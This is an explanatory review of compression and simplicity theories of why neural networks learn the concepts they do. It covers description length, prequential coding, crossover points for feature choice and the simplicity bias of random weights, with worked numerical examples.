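# Why trained models form the concepts they do: compression and simplicity explanations of learned representations

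## What a learned concept is, and what needs explaining

Compression and simplicity explanations of learned representations are a family of theories about why a trained neural network learns the internal distinctions it does. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into a single number, and gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. After many such steps, the outputs are mostly good. A language model's output is a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one).

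The basic training loss depends only on a network's outputs. Nobody specifies what the intermediate layers should detect, but they still learn to detect many things. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a network that learned to label scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers found that one of its units responded to airplanes, although the network was not trained to label them. Räz cautions that where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

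### Representation, feature and concept

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a network produces for an input, usually recorded at one layer as a long list of numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network can detect or encode, often as a direction in the space of those numbers. A concept is a distinction that the network draws internally and uses across many inputs, whether or not it has anything like human understanding.

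We need a way to test whether a network uses a concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the input is an instance of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the prediction. Researchers often check the first condition with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a property off the network's activity. Checking the second requires intervening on the network itself.

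A well-documented example of a learned concept is the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Some training text, such as source code and email archives, has a fixed line width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line already holds, although its input is a list of token numbers that shows neither letters nor layout. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) reports that a linear probe fitted to the activity after an early layer recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count. The average activity for each count lies on a twisting curve, rather than the straight line that the high R² might suggest, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in these averages.

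Gurnee and colleagues then set the activity in the leading dimensions of this curve to zero. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly at all elsewhere. In a second experiment, they took a prompt whose last line held 42 characters, subtracted the average activity for that count and added the average for a different one. This changed whether the model broke the line.

A probe without such a follow-up can mislead for three reasons, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks. The probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. Later layers may never use the information, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. Newer work therefore tends to report both kinds of evidence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*,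 Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotion words from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the model's preference for an activity it was offered (r = 0.71). The researchers measured preference with Elo scores, which are computed from pairwise choices. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the scores of the activities concerned by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303.

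### One set of outputs, many internal organisations

A low loss constrains a network's outputs much more than it constrains how the network computes them. For example, XOR is the function of two inputs *a* and *b* that is true when exactly one of them is true. It can be written as "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" or as "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)". The two formulas agree on all four possible inputs, so no training example could favour either. But the first computes "at least one is true" and "both are true" as intermediate steps, while the second computes "only *a* is true" and "only *b* is true". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counted 56 formulas for XOR at a nesting depth of three.

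Networks with different weights can also compute the same function. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares two networks that each have one input *x* and two ReLUs. When *x* is positive, the ReLUs contribute *x* and 2*x* to the output in one network and 1.5*x* each in the other, so both networks output 3*x*. When *x* is zero or negative, both output zero.

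Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full extent of this freedom for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where the first weight matrix W₁ produces the hidden representation h = W₁x and the second, W₂, maps it to the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the product. But the hidden representation becomes Qh, a rotated, stretched or sheared version of the old one. The complete set of solutions is even larger. Braun and colleagues illustrate it with a solution that has the lowest possible error and in which the hidden representations of the training items form the shape of an elephant. Requiring good generalisation or robustness to input noise does not rule out such solutions, but requiring the smallest possible weights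 does, because the training data then determine how similar any two hidden representations are. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks, where features can increase in number or change scale while the function stays the same.

Whether different training routes lead to different solutions is an empirical question. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw exactly the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce that image. The Picbreeder network had mostly one mechanism for each regularity in the picture. In the other network, separate mechanisms handled the same regularity in different places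 and interfered with things that should have been independent of them. Two small networks and one image cannot show how common this disorder is in large models, and Kumar and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that it occurs there too.

It can also be hard to tell whether two networks differ inside. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on clock arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) learned one of two distinct algorithms, or something more complex, depending on details such as their width. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later described both algorithms as versions of a single, more abstract one, with low-level differences. There is less room for variation in the final layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard technical assumptions, if two models behave the same,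 an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) converts one model's final-layer representations into the other's. Anything a linear probe can read from one final layer can therefore be read from the other by some linear probe.

Something besides the loss on the training data must therefore determine which solution training finds. It could be the architecture, the starting weights, the update rule or an added penalty. The resulting preference for some solutions over others is usually called inductive bias. Compression explanations hold that this bias favours solutions that are economical in some way.

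### Predicting well is coding briefly

Learning and compression are linked by an exact relation between probability and code length. If sender and receiver agree on the probabilities beforehand, the sender can use short codes for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. The best code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome with probability *p*, which is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits at 1/8.

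A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal for whole texts. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, keeps a share of the interval equal to the probability the model gave that token. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval of width 1/64. Each binary digit of a number halves the range in which the number can lie, so about six digits are enough to identify that interval, and six is the sum of the tokens' separate code lengths, 1 + 2 + 3. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that language-model training minimises this same sum as its loss, so a lower loss on a text means a shorter code for it.

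The relation lets us measure in bits how much a concept improves prediction. Suppose a line break occurs where a network without a character count gave it a probability of 1/8 and a network with a character count gave it 1/2. The count saves two bits at that token. Gurnee and colleagues measured this kind of saving in Claude 3.5 Haiku by zeroing the count and observing how much the loss rose at the line breaks.

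The calculation omits the bits needed to state the model's parameters. The receiver needs the model to decode the text, so, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, these bits strictly belong in the total. A two-part code includes them.

Papers on this topic often use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object in some fixed programming language. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that reproduces it, so its complexity is close to a million bits. Switching to another language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so experiments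 use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file.

The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in stating the other. Stating the roll of a fair die takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Stating it to someone who already knows whether it is odd or even takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so parity carries exactly 1 bit of information about the roll. In symbols, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where H(X) is the average number of bits needed to state X, and H(X|T) is the average number still needed once T is known. If X is a network's input and T is its representation of that input, I(X;T) measures how much information about the input the representation retains.

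### Four savings under one name

Writers on neural networks use "compression" for at least four different savings:

- a shorter description of the model and the data together, in bits;
- less information about the input in the representation, as mutual information measures it;
- smaller weights, usually in terms of the sum of their squares, which a training penalty called weight decay pushes down;
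- fewer dimensions for the features that a layer encodes.

Räz, for instance, uses the word both for the loss of irrelevant detail and for the effect of concepts competing for limited space in a layer. The two can occur together but don't have to.

The two ReLU networks show that having small weights is not the same as having a short description. If a unit contributes *c* times *x*, the sum of its squared weights is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights are both √*c*, which gives 2*c*. The minimum total is therefore 2 + 4 = 6 for the network whose units contribute *x* and 2*x*, and 3 + 3 = 6 for the network whose units each contribute 1.5*x*. A third network, with a single unit that contributes 3*x*, also has a minimum of 6. Weight decay penalizes all three equally at these minimums, but the single-unit network takes the fewest numbers to write down.

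A representation can keep the same information about the input while its sum of squares or number of dimensions changes. Halving all the hidden activity of a linear network and doubling the weights that read it out changes the sum of squares but not the information. Similarly, the 150 character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied could in principle sit on one line or occupy 150 separate directions, and the exact count would be recoverable either way. On a single line, neighbouring counts would be too close together for later layers to separate reliably, unless the activity for high counts became very large. Separate directions would use up much of the layer. The curve in six dimensions separates neighbouring counts better than a line would and uses less of the layer than 150 directions would.

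The claim that networks compress is too vague to test unless we specify which quantity becomes smaller, because that choice affects the predicted representation. Braun and colleagues compared the solutions with the smallest weights to those with the smallest hidden activity and readout weights. These solutions are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but they generally differ. On a task that required a network to place items in a hierarchy, the similarities between item representations matched the hierarchy in the solution with small activity, while in the solution with small weights they also reflected the statistics of the inputs.

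### How it works, why it formed, whether the output is right

A concept raises three separate questions: how it works, why training produced it, and whether an output that relies on it is correct. Interpretability research has mostly studied how concepts work. The character count works partly through attention heads, the components of a language model that compare tokens and move information between them. Some of these heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so the two match best shortly before the line is full.

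To explain how the concept formed, we have to show why training produced that count at all, and why the count has that shape. Saving bits at line breaks is a reason for some count to form, and the pressure on dimensions may explain the curve. Evidence of how a concept works doesn't necessarily show why it formed. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that emotion concepts form because a representation of people's emotional state makes it easier to predict what they write. That is plausible, but their interventions on the finished model test what the emotion directions do and provide little evidence about why those directions formed.

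Observations made during training come closer. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech, through 19 saved stages in the training of two small language models. At each stage they measured how sensitive the loss was to changes in activity along the directions a probe had found for the concept. The first clear peak in this sensitivity came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. These measurements show when the loss was sensitive to a concept, but they leave open why the network learned that distinction rather than another that might have lowered the loss as much.

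A good account of how concepts form may be short even though the trained network is not. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while training produces millions of weights that nobody knows how to summarise. The added complexity comes from facts about the world. Balloons, in their example, are made of rubber or foil, are often in the hands of children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No general principle yields such facts, so a learner has to get them from data. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the training code, the data and the random starting point together form a program that outputs the weights, and the data can make up nearly all of its length. A theory of formation might therefore state a compact rule for which distinctions emerge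 from given data, but it cannot list them without the data.

Lillicrap and Kording also doubted that anyone could compactly describe what a trained network computes in a complicated domain. The work on character counts has since described one mechanism in one model this way, which is still far from describing the whole model.

Whether an output is right also depends on facts outside the network. Gurnee and colleagues constructed character sequences that disrupt the counting mechanism, so that a concept that normally works causes the model to make mistakes. Freiesleben recalls a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Snow is easy to detect and predicted the label in training, which explains why the network came to rely on it, but the classifier will still fail on photographs where the two animals' backgrounds are swapped.

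## Description length: when adding a concept shortens the code

A classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them relies on a feature that is easy to learn and predicts well in training. The minimum description length principle measures both advantages in bits. It ranks models by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then to describe the data using it. On this account, a network acquires a concept when the concept saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model.

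### Two-part and prequential codes

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a set of photographs, but only the sender has the labels. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model *p*, which gives every possible label a probability, and then uses those probabilities to encode the labels. The total cost is

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the sum runs over all examples, each with an input *x* and a label *y*.

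This total depends heavily on how the sender encodes the model. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.32, and all the training labels together take about 199,000. At 32 bits per weight, a network that classified 98.4 per cent of test images correctly took more than 8.6 million bits for the weights alone. Compressing the network still left more than 400,000 bits, so sending the labels without a network would take fewer bits in either case.

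A prequential code avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender encodes a small first batch of labels, giving each possible label the same probability. Both sides train the network on that batch, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next one. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and can train an identical copy of the final network. Blier and Ollivier encoded the MNIST labels this way in 4,100 bits, with no extra bits needed for the model. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, they needed 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 when every label is given the same probability.

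Results of this kind made neural networks a standard tool for estimating how far data can be compressed. For this reason, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate how much learnable structure a dataset contains. It cites *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) as part of the evidence for using them.

To estimate the model's share of a prequential code, we subtract the number of bits the final network would need for the same labels. The remainder, known as the regret, is the extra bits spent encoding labels before the network had finished learning. On a graph of bits per label against labels seen, it is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If the curve falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.2 bits over the first 1,000 labels and then stays there, the area is 400 bits. If the same fall takes 5,000 labels, the area is 2,000 bits. A model is simple in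 this sense if the network learns it from few examples.

### The crossover

The expected cost of *N* labels is

L(p) + N × D_KL(p) + constant

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The constant is the code length of the labels under the true probabilities. It is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

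Now suppose that model *b* costs more to state than model *a* but predicts better. Their totals are equal when L(a) + N × D_KL(a) = L(b) + N × D_KL(b), which gives a crossover at

N* = (L(b) − L(a)) / (D_KL(a) − D_KL(b))

If *b* has an additional concept that takes 2,000 bits to state and saves 0.05 bits per label, N* is 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 labels. With 10,000 labels, the concept saves 500 bits and makes the code 1,500 bits longer overall, while with 100,000 it saves 5,000 bits and makes the code 3,000 bits shorter. A concept that saves two bits on one label in 40 and nothing on the rest also saves 0.05 bits per label on average, so a character count that helps only at line breaks can still shorten the code if there is enough text.

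*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to predict which features a network will rely on. Its example is sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. Photographs with water in the background often show water birds, so one model could use the background alone. A second could use the bird's body, which indicates the label wherever the photograph comes from. A third could use everything in the picture, including clues to where the photograph comes from and how background and label are related there. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the preferred model can change twice.

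| What the model uses | Model cost (bits) | Excess bits per label | Total for 10,000 labels | Total for 60,000 labels | Total for 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1,000 | 0.15 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 31,000 |
| Bird's body | 3,000 | 0.10 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 23,000 |
| All clues | 13,000 | 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |

The background model has the shortest code up to 40,000 labels, and the body model has the shortest from there to 100,000. In the first range, more data helps remove the background shortcut. Beyond 100,000 labels, more data has the opposite effect, because the model that uses all clues then has the shortest code, and its complicated set of clues may fail on photographs from a new place. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can therefore protect a network from unreliable features. But there may be no safe range. If the model that uses all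 clues took only 5,000 bits to describe, it would overtake the background model at about 26,700 labels, and the body model would never have the shortest code.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues altered Coloured MNIST, a standard task with coloured images of handwritten digits. The network has to decide whether a digit is 5 or higher. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, the digits labelled "5 or higher" are red and the rest are green, and in the other the colours are swapped. The rightmost column of pixels can hold a watermark, a random black-and-white pattern from that environment's bank. A network that has memorised the banks can use the watermark to identify the environment.

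Their first experiment has no watermarks, and three-quarters of the images come from one environment. Colour then predicts the label 75 per cent of the time, while digit shape always does. A model that uses only colour needs at least 0.81 bits per label, and one that reads the digits perfectly needs none. In the second experiment, the environments are equally common, so colour alone carries no information about the label. Marty and colleagues also flip 15 per cent of the labels, so a model that reads the digits perfectly still needs about 0.61 bits per label. Colour and watermark together determine every label, including the flipped ones, but the network has to learn 100 patterns to use them.

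They estimated the code length of each feature separately. For digit shape, they shuffled everything else so that only shape predicted the label. They trained new networks on larger and larger samples and used the area under the learning curve as the code length of the model. They used the loss on held-out images from the original task as the code length per label. They included partly trained networks among the candidates, since a network can use a rough version of digit shape before it learns the details of handwriting. At each dataset size, they predicted the candidate with the shortest total code length.

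They also trained networks on the original task, with all the features present, and measured which feature each network relied on by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. As a check, they also tested the networks on images in which only one feature was related to the label.

In both experiments, the networks changed their main feature at about the predicted dataset size. In the second, reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell as the networks began to use the watermarks. When Marty and colleagues varied the amount of noise and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where the two are equal, which rules out a large constant error that the correlation alone would not reveal.

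The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts. Near the crossover they used both kinds of feature, while each candidate model used only one. The experiments also used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and simple images. Larger tests would take a lot of compute, because every point on the learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

Based on the formula, Marty and colleagues also expect the crossover to come earlier in more varied environments, where networks would abandon a shortcut sooner because it predicts less well. They suggest that pretraining has a similar effect because a network that has already learned about shapes from other data needs fewer additional bits to use them in a new task.

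### Memorising or generalising from a prompt

The same trade-off can appear within a single training run if every step brings new data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They used transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

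One of the three settings uses a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the transformer has to predict the next ball. It could memorise the mix in every urn and work out which urn the sequence probably comes from. Or it could count the balls of each type so far and assume that the next ones will follow similar proportions, which also works for an unfamiliar urn. The transformer has a similar choice in the other two settings, which involve linear regression and the classification of noisy items.

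With few urns, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. With many, they behaved like the generalising one. In between, they often generalised first and memorised later. This order is hard to explain by the loss alone, because memorising gives a lower loss on the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by adding a penalty for complexity. In their theory, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

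η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2

*N* is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these complexities by running several ordinary compression programs on the code and data each predictor needs and taking the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, so its complexity grows with the number of urns. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalising. The loss term favours memorising and grows with *N*, so it eventually outweighs the complexity term.

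If α is 0 and β is 1, the two predictors are equally likely at the crossover derived above, apart from a constant factor. If α is positive, evidence accumulates more slowly as training goes on. For example, when α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term makes the crossover come four times later.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs under some training conditions and used them to predict the outputs under others. The predictions fit closely, with a mean R² of 0.97 for linear regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns and a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification. The theory also predicted that the time before a transformer starts to memorise would grow more than proportionally with the number of urns. The measurements followed the predicted curve except at the last two switches. Lowering the learning rate during training had kept the transformers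 closer to the predicted course, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that this effect faded as training went on.

The evidence supports the form of the trade-off more strongly than the exact penalty. The formula makes many predictions from only three fitted numbers, but the penalty depends on the network as well as on the predictor, since wider transformers memorised more and needed a smaller β. The researchers also knew the two candidates in advance, and they tested the formula only on sequences from the training urns.

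Experiments on language models provide similar but less direct evidence. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, argue that a model has less reason to store information in its weights if the training prompts already supply it. In terms of the crossover formula, storing the information then saves fewer bits per token, so N* rises. They fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents in the prompt. Models trained with more documents from the question's subject did better at test time when given supporting documents, but worse without any.

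In a separate experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models on four artificial tasks, varying the number of examples in the prompt. More examples made the models rely more on the prompt in two of the tasks, and the average gradient size fell only in those two. Uzunoglu and colleagues interpret smaller gradients as a sign of a simpler solution, but gradient size is not a code length, so the experiment does not test the formula itself.

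### The cost depends on the language

In theory, L(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model. No algorithm can compute it in general, but as *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains, a search through all programs can find better and better upper bounds. However, the crossover depends on the difference between two models' values of L(p), and upper bounds on those values don't determine the difference. In the earlier example, if we overestimate only the larger L(p) by 1,000 bits, the predicted crossover moves from 40,000 labels to 60,000.

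The prequential estimate of model complexity has a similar weakness. It is the difference between two code lengths, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that this difference need not be an upper bound on the model's complexity, because each length is itself only an upper bound. The paper also uses a stricter method, requential coding, in which a student network trains on artificial data generated by a teacher network. Each step adds to the code length according to how far the two networks' predictions differ, and the result is an explicit code for the student. Prequential estimates were usually higher than requential ones, but the two correlated well across the datasets.

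Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, have since proved a guarantee for the prequential estimate, though for a different quantity. They measure the description length of the trained weights by how probable the training procedure makes those weights, given the inputs. On average, the regret is at least this length, provided the network fits its training labels well without memorising them so strongly that they can almost be recovered from the weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for realistic networks. Three of the 99 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length. All three had fitted their training data very poorly.

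A deeper problem is that a string's complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and hardly matters for a very long string. For short strings it is "a fundamental problem", according to *LT^2C^2* (2013), since any given string has the lowest possible complexity in some language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes constructing such a language by taking an ordinary one and adding a very short command that runs a particular long program. Kolmogorov expected less contrived languages to agree much better. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his view that the estimates from "reasonable" choices would converge on hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

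Even hundreds of bits can shift a crossover. If C is 300, the complexity of each model can change by up to 300 bits, so the difference of 2,000 bits can become anything from 1,400 to 2,600. The predicted crossover then lies between 28,000 and 52,000 labels. If C is in the tens of thousands, the order of the two complexities can reverse, and the model that predicts better may give the shorter total code from the start.

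One reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because predictions made with different languages converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses this convergence for Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. But the theory of feature choice is about what happens at a particular dataset size, before the differences between languages have disappeared. The convergence result also does not carry over to methods that a computer can run.

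Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* why no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never learns it. A trained network is a computable predictor, so it must be better suited to some patterns than to others. To predict which patterns it will learn, we need to know what is simple for that network.

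### The risk of circularity

Marty and colleagues use the network's own training procedure as the description language. A watermark may then take many bits to describe for one architecture and few for another. This avoids an arbitrary choice of language but creates a risk of circularity. If we infer that colour is simple from a network's reliance on it, we cannot then use that simplicity to explain the reliance.

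Their experiment avoids this circularity because the prequential code lengths come from separate training runs, in which only one feature predicts the label. These estimates can be fixed before a network is trained on all the features together, so the prediction could turn out wrong. The high correlation is therefore evidence that the code lengths predict feature choice, but weaker evidence that compression is the reason. Both the code lengths and the outcome came from the same type of network, and a feature that a network learns quickly when it is the only predictor might be chosen over other features for some other reason. The complexity estimates of Wurgaft and colleagues are independent of the transformers, but the exponents that turn them into a penalty are not.

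A code for the weights that involves no training would give a more independent test. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) used such a code in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. It writes each weight as a fraction and counts the bits of the numerator and denominator, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000. They started from small networks that each already predicted the strings of a simple artificial language perfectly. The one for balanced parentheses took 113 bits.

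An evolutionary search that minimised the two-part code kept the parentheses network at 113 bits. When the search penalised squared weights instead, it produced a network of 1,140 bits. This larger network encoded the training strings in 4.2 per cent fewer bits than the true probabilities would, but needed 10.7 per cent more than the optimum for the test strings. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect networks and worsened test performance in all three languages where Abudy and colleagues could apply it, with or without a penalty on the weights.

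Ordinary training therefore does not minimise this two-part code, even when it starts from a short and perfect solution. A different code might rank the solutions differently, but the worse performance on test strings does not depend on how we encode the weights. The switches that Marty and colleagues observed occur regularly in particular tasks, but gradient descent does not guarantee them. Where training favours short codes, something else must produce that preference, such as a bias towards simple functions that networks may have before training.

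### From a predictor to a concept

Even if the theory correctly predicted which model is selected, it would not explain how the network works inside, because L(p) and D_KL(p) depend only on the function from inputs to probabilities. The two formulas for XOR compute the same function through different intermediate steps, so they have the same L(p) and D_KL(p).

Prequential coding does not remove the difficulty. As Yang and colleagues note, all of the code's bits encode labels and none encode weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states that its related measure captures predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information". The experiments have the same limit. Accuracy falls when Marty and colleagues shuffle the digit shapes, which shows that the network uses shape, but not whether it has a separate representation of loops or straight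 strokes. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs without examining their weights. Neither group looked for a part of the network that meets Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept.

A defender of the theory can reply that a short program has to be well organised. If ten kinds of prediction depend on the same distinction, and stating it takes 2,000 bits, then ten separate copies take 20,000 bits, while a single copy takes 2,000 plus a short reference for each use. The shortest program should therefore contain distinctions that it reuses, much like concepts. But a trained network can keep separate copies and still give the right outputs, as the gradient-trained skull network of Kumar and colleagues did.

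## Which functions networks favour, and in what order they learn them

Abudy and colleagues found that gradient descent can move away from a short, perfect solution, so we need another reason why trained networks often compute simple functions. One explanation starts before training, with how many weight settings produce each function.

### Counting the settings behind each function

If far more weight settings produce one function than another, a search through the possible weights is more likely to end at the first function. Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes a network simple enough for us to count the settings by hand.

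The inputs and the output of this network are true or false. Each hidden unit tests one condition, such as "*a* and not *b*". A first-layer weight of 1 means the input must be true, −1 means it must be false, and 0 means it doesn't matter. A unit whose weights are all 0 has no effect. The output is true if at least one condition holds or, when the output sign is reversed, if none does. With two inputs and two hidden units, the four first-layer weights have 3⁴ = 81 possible settings, and the choice of sign doubles this to 162, for only 16 possible functions.

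| Function | Number of such functions | Settings for each | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one input or its opposite | 4 | 18 | 11.1% |
| Singles out one of the four input combinations, such as "*a* and *b*" or its opposite | 8 | 9 | 5.6% |
| Always true or always false | 2 | 5 | 3.1% |
| True when the inputs differ (XOR) or when they match | 2 | 4 | 2.5% |

Many settings copy *a*, because a redundant second condition, such as "*a* and *b*", doesn't change the output. XOR needs both hidden units to be exactly right. At this size, constant functions are an exception to the pattern that simpler functions have more settings, because two conditions rarely cover every case. In Mingard's random samples with four inputs, a constant function was the most common.

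Nobody can count the settings of a larger network, but we can sample them. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this and compared the results with a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, and K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits has a probability of at most about one in a million. At 40 bits, the limit is about one in a trillion.

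The bound relies on the relation between probability and code length. Anyone who knows how the network is built can assign *f* a code of about −log₂ P(f) bits, so if the network's design takes few bits to state, every common function has a short description. The bound is an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be rare. It also does not prove that a particular network is biased, which Valle Pérez and colleagues established by experiment.

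The network had seven true-or-false inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Across ten billion random settings of its parameters, a few functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, every setting would almost certainly have given a different one. The probability of the *r*th most common function was close to 1/(128 ln 2 × *r*), or roughly 1 per cent for the most common function and half that for the next.

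Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a function's complexity by applying the Lempel–Ziv method, which counts new patterns as a string is read, to the function's 128 outputs in order. All the common functions had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for it. They found a similar relation for a larger image network, using its labels for 1,000 photographs.

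### Weakening the bias

These results show that random weights favour simple functions, but some other property of the networks might still explain why they generalise after training. To separate these explanations, we can change how strongly random weights favour simple functions. This is difficult with ReLUs because P(f) hardly depends on how we draw the weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, instead used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. When a deep tanh network has large random weights, its behaviour becomes chaotic and complex functions become more common.

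The experiments used networks with seven inputs and ten layers. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, and was then tested on the other 64. Any such training set is consistent with 2⁶⁴ functions, about 18 billion billion, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8 generalised much worse on simple targets than those with a standard deviation of 1, but both did badly on very complex targets.

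The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to give a function at each level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), a factor of 2^(0.2K) remains. Functions with a complexity of 100 bits are then, taken together, 2¹⁶ or about 65,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20 bits. In the network with large weights, complex functions were collectively more likely in this way, and training did not overcome this.

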